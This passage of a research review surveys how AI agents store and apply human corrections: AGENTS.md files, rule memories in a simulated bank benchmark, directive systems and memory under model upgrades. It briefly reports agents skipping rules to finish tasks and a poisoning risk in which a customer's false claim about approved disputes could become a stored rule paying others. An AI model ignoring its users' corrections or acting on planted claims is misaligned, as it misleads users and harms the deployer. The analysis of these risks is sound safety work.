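Ordinary fine-tuning has given mixed results. Liu, Pandit and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 on descriptions of the invented changes, and it learned almost nothing usable. Training on worked examples raised its score to 29.4%, compared with 11.8% when the description was in the prompt, but its score on a general programming test fell from 67.1% to 37.3%. An earlier version of the same model learned nearly as much without any such loss, so a team would have to test each model to find out whether fine-tuning had harmed its general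 programming ability.

Fine-tuning may be more useful for teaching a model to read corrections. Liu, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with RAFT, one of the methods compared with PatchRAG, and tested it on functions left out of the training. When the prompt contained full information about the function, fine-tuning raised the score from 71.3% to 85.3%. Without that information, the fine-tuned model still solved only 1.7% of the tasks. Customers with black-box access can't do this training either, but they can choose a model that already follows documentation well.

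### Instruction files kept with the code

Programmers who use coding agents usually write their corrections in an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. The file sits in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, and more than 60,000 public repositories have one. The agent's software adds the file to the prompt at the start of every task, so it works like a system prompt that programmers can edit. Unlike the library documentation that STACKFEED rewrites, it does not depend on a retriever.

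Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Four agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. They also attempted 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction file, with and without a generated one.

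| Instruction file | Change in success rate | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, popular projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated, lesser-known projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | +2.4 points | about +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The increase in cost for the developers' files ranged from about 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to about 42% for GPT-5.2.

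The agents followed the instructions. When an instruction file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. Following instructions also explains much of the extra cost, because agents with an instruction file ran more tests, read more files and, where Gloaguen and colleagues could measure it, did more reasoning. Many of the instruction files included a project overview, but this did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

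This is more encouraging for experts' corrections than the success rates are. An engineer who adds a line about `bw_adjust` wants the agent to stop making one mistake. The line can't help with a task that involves no charts, and most of the 138 tasks probably had nothing to do with any given line in the file. To test such corrections, researchers would have to collect agents' mistakes, add a line about each, and set new tasks that invite the same mistakes. The figures for uv suggest that the agents would usually comply, though the wording of an instruction can also matter.

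*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study, found no improvement in correctness on three Python projects, and its data rule out a gain of more than about 10–15 points. Giving the agent only selected parts of the context did reduce how often it needlessly ran all of a project's tests.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found savings, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found extra costs. With an AGENTS.md file, agents wrote 20% less text on average and finished 20% sooner. Most of the reduction in text came from a few very long runs, which suggests that the file sometimes stopped an agent from getting lost. The two studies used different tasks and measured cost differently, so both results could be right. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that the study that found savings treated each file as a single unit. That study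 therefore can't show which instructions saved the agents work.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and using handwritten ones only for requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project. An expert's correction fits that description. It should name the library version and include a working example, as the results for changed functions suggest. Someone also needs to maintain it, because the note about Seaborn 0.13.0 may be wrong for a later version, and an agent that follows instructions will follow outdated ones too. Since the file is stored with the code, the programmer who upgrades Seaborn can correct the note in the same set of changes.

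## Customer-service and analyst agents that keep corrections as rules

Programmers write the notes in an AGENTS.md file by hand, but an agent that serves customers or analyses accounts could write its own note after each correction, as a rule giving the right action for a particular situation. Meta (2026) describes a system for compliance reviews that turns experts' one-off corrections into text for later retrieval, and reports that the system saves them substantial time.

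A rule can apply to more questions than a question-and-answer pair in PatchRAG's memory. The rule "If a patient wants to collect medicines after 6 pm, explain that the pharmacy is closed" fits Ben's question about his tablets, although the two share few words. But the broader the condition, the greater the risk that the rule also applies to a question like Chloe's. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, stores an engineer's corrections as rules for "inputs resembling this one", so the model has to determine which inputs are similar enough. Other systems state the condition explicitly.

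### A simulated bank with 97 tasks

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents in a simulated bank. The bank's 698 documents describe accounts, cards and internal procedures, and the agent must search for the relevant ones. A second language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the bank's database is in exactly the right state when the conversation ends. The average task requires about 19 documents and 9.5 actions.

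The best agent in the original tests completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even with all the necessary documents in the prompt, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the right policy was only part of the difficulty.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, used this bank to test whether an agent could learn from its mistakes. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, and the store of rules started empty. After each conversation, one version of the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. A second also received the verified sequence of actions whenever it failed. A third had no memory and searched the bank's documents each time.

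### From a failed conversation to a stored rule

In task 008, a customer wants the highest interest rate on savings and is willing to open other products to get it. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for savers who also take out a Crypto Cash Back credit card. Other savings accounts pay a basic rate that is higher than the rate with the bonus, but Shi and colleagues report that many agents choose the bonus.

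Mistral Large, an openly released model, failed this task on its first attempt. The software then gave it the verified actions and a list of the differences from what it had done, and told it to write one rule. In the paper's format, an invented rule for this task might read:

*WHEN a customer wants the highest savings rate and is willing to open other products, THEN open the [name] account. Do not add the Crypto Cash Back card.*

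The first half of each rule must name the customer's goal and some visible behaviour that distinguishes this case from similar ones. The second half must copy product names, amounts and other critical values exactly, and the software rejects a rule that leaves one out. The agent may not add exceptions of its own. If an existing rule gives a different action for a similar situation, the agent merges the two into one rule with two branches. At the clinic, this would produce one rule about closing times, with a branch for the pharmacy and another for the blood-test desk.

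Spark stores each rule with a question that a future agent might ask when it needs the rule. The next conversation began with a reminder to search memory before answering and to reread any verified rule before changing an account. The agent then had to follow the rule or explain why it did not apply. Mistral completed task 008 on its second, third and fourth attempts. Without a memory, it had completed the task once in four attempts.

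In task 053, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order of the two requests matters. Mistral and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed this task all four times, even though they received the verified solution after each failure. The search may have missed the rule, or the agent may have found it but made a mistake elsewhere.

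Feedback that shows only that an agent failed does not identify the correct action. The instructions therefore allow the agent to store only a warning against the action it took. After a success, the agent may store the action that worked.

### How much the agents improved

The hold rate in this table is the chance that an agent that completed a task also completed it on the next attempt.

| Model and feedback | Success rate | Tasks completed at least once | Hold rate |
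|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdicts only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, verified solutions | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verified solutions | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 83% |

The success rates are averages over all four attempts, including the first, when the agent had no rule for the task yet, so they understate the improvement by the fourth attempt. With verified solutions, Mistral went from 9 completed tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48.

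Sonnet still failed about half the tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had received the verified solution after every earlier failure. Many of these tasks require a long series of correct actions, and a rule about the decisive action does not prevent mistakes in the others.

Even an agent without a memory has a hold rate, because its successes are concentrated on the tasks it finds easy. With verified solutions, Mistral's hold rate was only four points higher than with no memory, well within the margin of error. Mistral's rules helped it complete more tasks, but there is little sign that they made it reliable. Sonnet's improvement of 13 points is statistically significant.

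With verdicts alone, Mistral completed half as many tasks, and most were probably among the easier ones, so its high hold rate does not mean that verdicts are better feedback. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never completed without a memory, it completed 5 with verdicts and 22 with verified solutions.

### Little carried over from one task to another

The agent may have just been looking up the answer to a task it had already seen. Tablan and colleagues argue against this because the simulated customer words things differently each time, the agent never sees the customer's hidden instructions, and another model can use the rules. These points are fair, but the customer's goal and the correct actions stayed the same. This resembles the PatchRAG test, where every question reworded one that already had a correction.

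The experiment partly tests whether the agents learned anything general about banking from the rules, because they attempted every task once before repeating any. Towards the end of the first round, the store held rules from most of the other tasks, so any general lessons should have made the agent's first attempts more successful than those of the agent with no memory. Mistral completed 9 tasks on the first attempt with memory and 6 without, and Sonnet completed 26 with memory and 22 without, which is no clear difference. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks have little in common and each depends on its own decisive rule.

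Rules of this kind could still be worthwhile for a bank whose customers keep asking for the same things, but the feedback would be much worse. The benchmark's software was always right and replied at once, whereas a supervisor may take days, miss a failure or give the wrong correction. Tablan and colleagues did not include such errors in their study, and they ran each version of the experiment only once.

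### Tasks the agents could do before

Stored rules can also make an agent fail tasks that it could complete without them. Mistral sometimes completed 13 tasks with no memory. It never completed two of them when it learned from verdicts, and three when it learned from verified solutions. Sonnet failed 6 of the 40 tasks that it had sometimes completed with no memory. Chance could explain most of Sonnet's failures, since it had completed five of those six tasks only once without a memory.

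The sixth, task 057, looks more like a real regression. Sonnet completed it three times out of four with no memory, never with its own rules, and every time with Mistral's rules. A misleading rule in Sonnet's own store would explain this, though one task among 97 is weak evidence.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) has clearer examples from coding agents. It looked at 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without a memory. Across five memory systems, it found 115 failed runs in which a stored memory had visibly influenced the wrong decision. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. The agents tended to treat a memory as the solution instead of checking whether it suited the new task.

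Even correct old solutions could cause these failures. *COUNTERMEM*, which tests every correction before storing it, found that applying verified corrections to decisions they don't suit could reverse the gains from memory. Its software therefore includes a separate, trained selector that can leave memory unused. Tablan's agent has to make the same judgement itself, mid-conversation, with a reminder in its prompt that favours following the rule.

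### Turning corrections into directives

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, concentrated on getting an agent to obey a correction once it has one. Their agents work as financial analysts and customer-support staff. Users correct them in passing, with remarks such as "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts". The system handles such remarks in four steps:

1. It groups the corrections that one person makes in one conversation, up to the point where that person accepts the result. If someone corrects the same thing three times, only the final version counts.
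2. A language model rewrites each group as a short command, such as "Include USD next to monetary amounts". It labels the command as a matter of format or content, and records the point in the conversation at which knowing it would have prevented the mistake.
3. The software merges duplicates, replaces a person's older rules with newer ones, and marks rules from different people that conflict.
4. When a new request comes in, the agent gets the format rules and any others that already apply. After each action, the software searches again and adds rules that have become relevant.

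The agent receives format rules at the start because a similarity search would rarely find them. A request for a report on a company called Beta, for example, has nothing in common with a rule about dollar amounts. Later searches find rules that depend on what the agent discovers. An analyst may want a particular revenue measure only for large business clients, and the agent may not know that Beta is one until it has looked the company up.

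If two people's rules conflict, the person making the request gets their own rule. If that person has not given one, the software uses the rule supported by the most corrections, or neither rule if there is a tie. This would work well for CataractBot's dispute over washing hair if the software treated the patient's surgeon as the person making the request. If a surgeon had corrected the bot's answer to two weeks, all their patients would be told two weeks, and nobody would need to maintain a separate section for each doctor. But the method treats every conflict as a difference in preference. If one analyst is wrong about how to calculate revenue, the software will keep giving that analyst the wrong figure.

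### What 95% compliance means

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system on DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios they wrote themselves. In a typical scenario, the agent receives corrections while working on one company and must then apply them to another, which tests reuse better than repeating the same task. GPT-4 scored how fully each response met a list of criteria, and simple programs checked details such as which tools the agent had used.

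| What the agent received | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No memory | 10% |
| Passages from past conversations, found by plain retrieval | 55% |
| The same passages with added labels | 63% |
| Records linked by person, subject and sequence | 70% |
| Linked records, plus rules from the agent's own tool errors | 82% |
| Short directives, inserted when relevant | 95% |

The directives were also shorter, at about 159 tokens per request compared with 1,705 for plain retrieval. Compliance stayed between 93% and 97% with five other models.

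Part of the improvement came from the agent learning from its own failed tool calls, not from experts. In the ten scenarios that test this, the score rose from 10% to 90%. In the other scenarios, compliance still rose from about 62% to 96%. The last step in the table introduced the directives, the timing and the handling of conflicts together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor report that the full system never made the agent fail a scenario that it passed without a memory, though there were only seven such scenarios. The full system improved on three of the four earlier versions, which scored zero on one of the seven, a scenario designed to lead the agent to apply a rule where it did not belong. But it scored 75% on a scenario about a preference that changes over time, where the two versions before it scored 100%.

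The same two people designed the system and its weaker versions, the scenarios and the scoring criteria, and adapted some of the competing products. They acknowledge this. Even well-meaning developers tend to test for problems they have already thought about and solved.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, provide a useful comparison because they started from real corrections. They collected 142 cases in which a coding agent had gone against a user's correction, and turned some of them into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. A typical correction was to clean up temporary files before finishing. The figures are averages over six models:

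| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories found by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with a program checking the result | 70.1% |

In this test, agents failed almost half the checks even with the right rule in the prompt. Some repeated the rule in their plans but then did not apply it, or prioritized finishing the task over following it. Choosing the relevant rules made no difference, but checking the work afterwards did. The test was small, and Zhou and colleagues were also developing a product-like system of their own, but the results suggest that a firm should expect less than 95% from real corrections in long tasks. Adding an automatic check wherever a rule allows one could improve the results.

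### Reasons did not make the rules work better

Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested. They explain that a model given the reason for a rule sometimes evaluates that reason and then doesn't follow the rule.

Most DC-Bench scenarios count departing from a rule as a failure, but in practice it is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a clinic has a rule to send patients to the side entrance because builders are working at the front. An agent that knows the reason could work out that the rule no longer applies once the builders have left, while an agent given only the command would keep sending people to the side. DC-Bench has few cases like this, so its results probably understate how much it helps to give an agent the reason for a rule.

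An engineer who finds an odd rule two years later cannot judge whether to delete it without knowing why somebody added it. The rule store can keep the reason and the author's name beside each rule and leave them out of the prompt.

### Sorting memories by type made little difference

The more elaborate systems, which label, link and sort their corrections, take effort to build and maintain. *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the sorting is worthwhile. Its system, MERIT, helps a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write database queries. When a query is wrong, the model gets up to seven attempts to repair it. MERIT then stores the successful repair, or the last failed one if none succeeds, and labels it with a type of error. When the model makes a later mistake, MERIT first searches the memories of the same type.

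Vo and colleagues compared this with a simpler system that ranked the memories in the same way but stored them all together. They also tried a third system, in which the model writes reflections on its failures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Spider and BIRD, two public sets of database questions.

| Method | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without memories | 66.34 | 47.35 |
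| Memories in one pile | 69.79 | 48.15 |
| MERIT | 69.79 | 48.44 |
| Written reflections | 68.38 | 51.24 |

MERIT tied with the single pile on Spider, and its lead on BIRD was far too small to be reliable, partly because only about 48% of its labels were right. MERIT assigned the labels from the database's error messages, but most of the wrong queries ran without an error and returned the wrong data.

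Memories of failed repairs added at most 0.13 points. This fits the banking results, where warnings about what to avoid helped much less than verified solutions. Where a memory came from mattered more. When Vo and colleagues excluded memories from the database being queried, accuracy fell by 0.93 points on Spider and 2.74 on BIRD. A correction about how one company's tables fit together is hard to replace with experience from other databases.

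These results do not directly contradict *Decision Context*, because MERIT stores examples of repairs rather than commands and helps with one query at a time. They do show why a sophisticated memory should be compared with a simple one, with everything else kept equal. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's plain retrieval differed from their final system in almost every respect, so some of their additions may be unnecessary. A firm could reasonably start with a plain list of short, clear rules and add complexity only if it measurably helps. MERIT's results are also limited, since they come from one small model that was always told whether its query was right.

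### Who may write to the store

An error in a shared store can reach one person after another, as CataractBot's wrong telephone number did. If an agent also stores what customers tell it, somebody may gain from planting an error. In task 027 of the banking test, a customer says the bank has approved all their disputes and asks for the money, but the bank's records show a dispute still under review. Shi and colleagues found that many agents go ahead without checking. An agent that turned this conversation into a rule might then pay other customers too.

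Tablan and colleagues therefore have the agent add its rule to the store only after the conversation has ended and the verdict is known, and a filter rejects malicious content. In the experiments where one model used another's rules, it could read the store but not change it. No person reviewed the rules, which was acceptable because the benchmark's verdicts were always correct. In a real bank, the verdicts would come from people, who make mistakes. The agent is also told never to contradict or weaken a verified rule, so a wrong one would be hard to remove.

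TellOnce gives the user more power. It changes a rule based only on the user's own words, and removes one only when the user takes it back. This is sensible for a programmer's personal assistant, because the programmer is the authority on how they like to work. If a bank's shared store of rules worked the same way, customers could rewrite the bank's policies.

An agent that talks to customers should therefore be allowed to read the shared rules and, at most, suggest new ones. Someone responsible for the policy should approve new rules, as CataractBot's senior surgeon does with corrections. The store should also record who proposed and approved each rule, so that staff can find and remove everything that came from an unreliable source. Approval lengthens the correction lag, but a bank could shorten the review for low-risk rules, such as those about report formats, and keep the full review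 for rules about moving money.

### When the vendor replaces the model

A deployer can move stored rules to a new model, but that model may use them differently. Tablan and colleagues tested this by giving each of their two models the finished store the other had built.

| Model | No memory | Own rules, average of four attempts | The other model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
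| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Both models benefited from inherited rules. Mistral did better with Sonnet's rules than it had on even its fourth attempt with its own, when it completed 23.7% of the tasks. Tablan and colleagues point out that Sonnet had completed many tasks that Mistral could not. But Mistral's store should also have contained a rule for nearly every task, because each failure produced one from the verified solution. Sonnet may have written clearer rules. If so, a firm that runs a cheap model could have a stronger one write its rules.

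Inherited memories do not always work this well. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, take notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions from each other's notes. One model's accuracy was 9.9 percentage points higher than with its own notes, and the other's was 13.3 points lower. An earlier check had found that Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 64.5%, which probably explains much of the difference. When facts were stored in fixed fields for subject, relation and value, switching models barely changed accuracy.

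Most of the errors with notes came from details the writer had left out, which no later model can recover from the notes alone. Goyal and Ray never reached their target of 90% of the new model's normal performance when they tried to repair the notes without the original histories. With the histories, they reached it in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. A deployer should therefore keep the expert's original words, along with the question and the wrong answer that prompted them, even after the agent has turned the correction into a rule.

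The separate model that turns text into numbers for the search also gets replaced. The old and new versions produce lists of numbers that can't be compared with each other, even when the lists have the same length and the database accepts both without an error. In Goyal and Ray's test, converting the whole store to a newer version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0.

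A better model may also no longer need some of the rules. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) built a set of lessons with a mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to other models. The lessons mainly covered good habits, such as what to verify before acting. Claude Opus 5 scored 15.6 points higher with them when serving simulated shop customers, but only one point higher with airline customers, where it scored close to 90% without them.

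Rules about good habits make up for a model's weaknesses, which may differ in the next model. Rules that record local facts, such as the pharmacy's closing time, are still needed when the model changes. Before switching models, the deployer can test the new one on past corrections, with and without the stored rules. Rules that no longer help are candidates for removal, since the agent could apply any stored rule in the wrong place. Vahdat and Vaezipoor add that a rule's position in the prompt also needs retesting, because a position that works with one model may not work with its successor.
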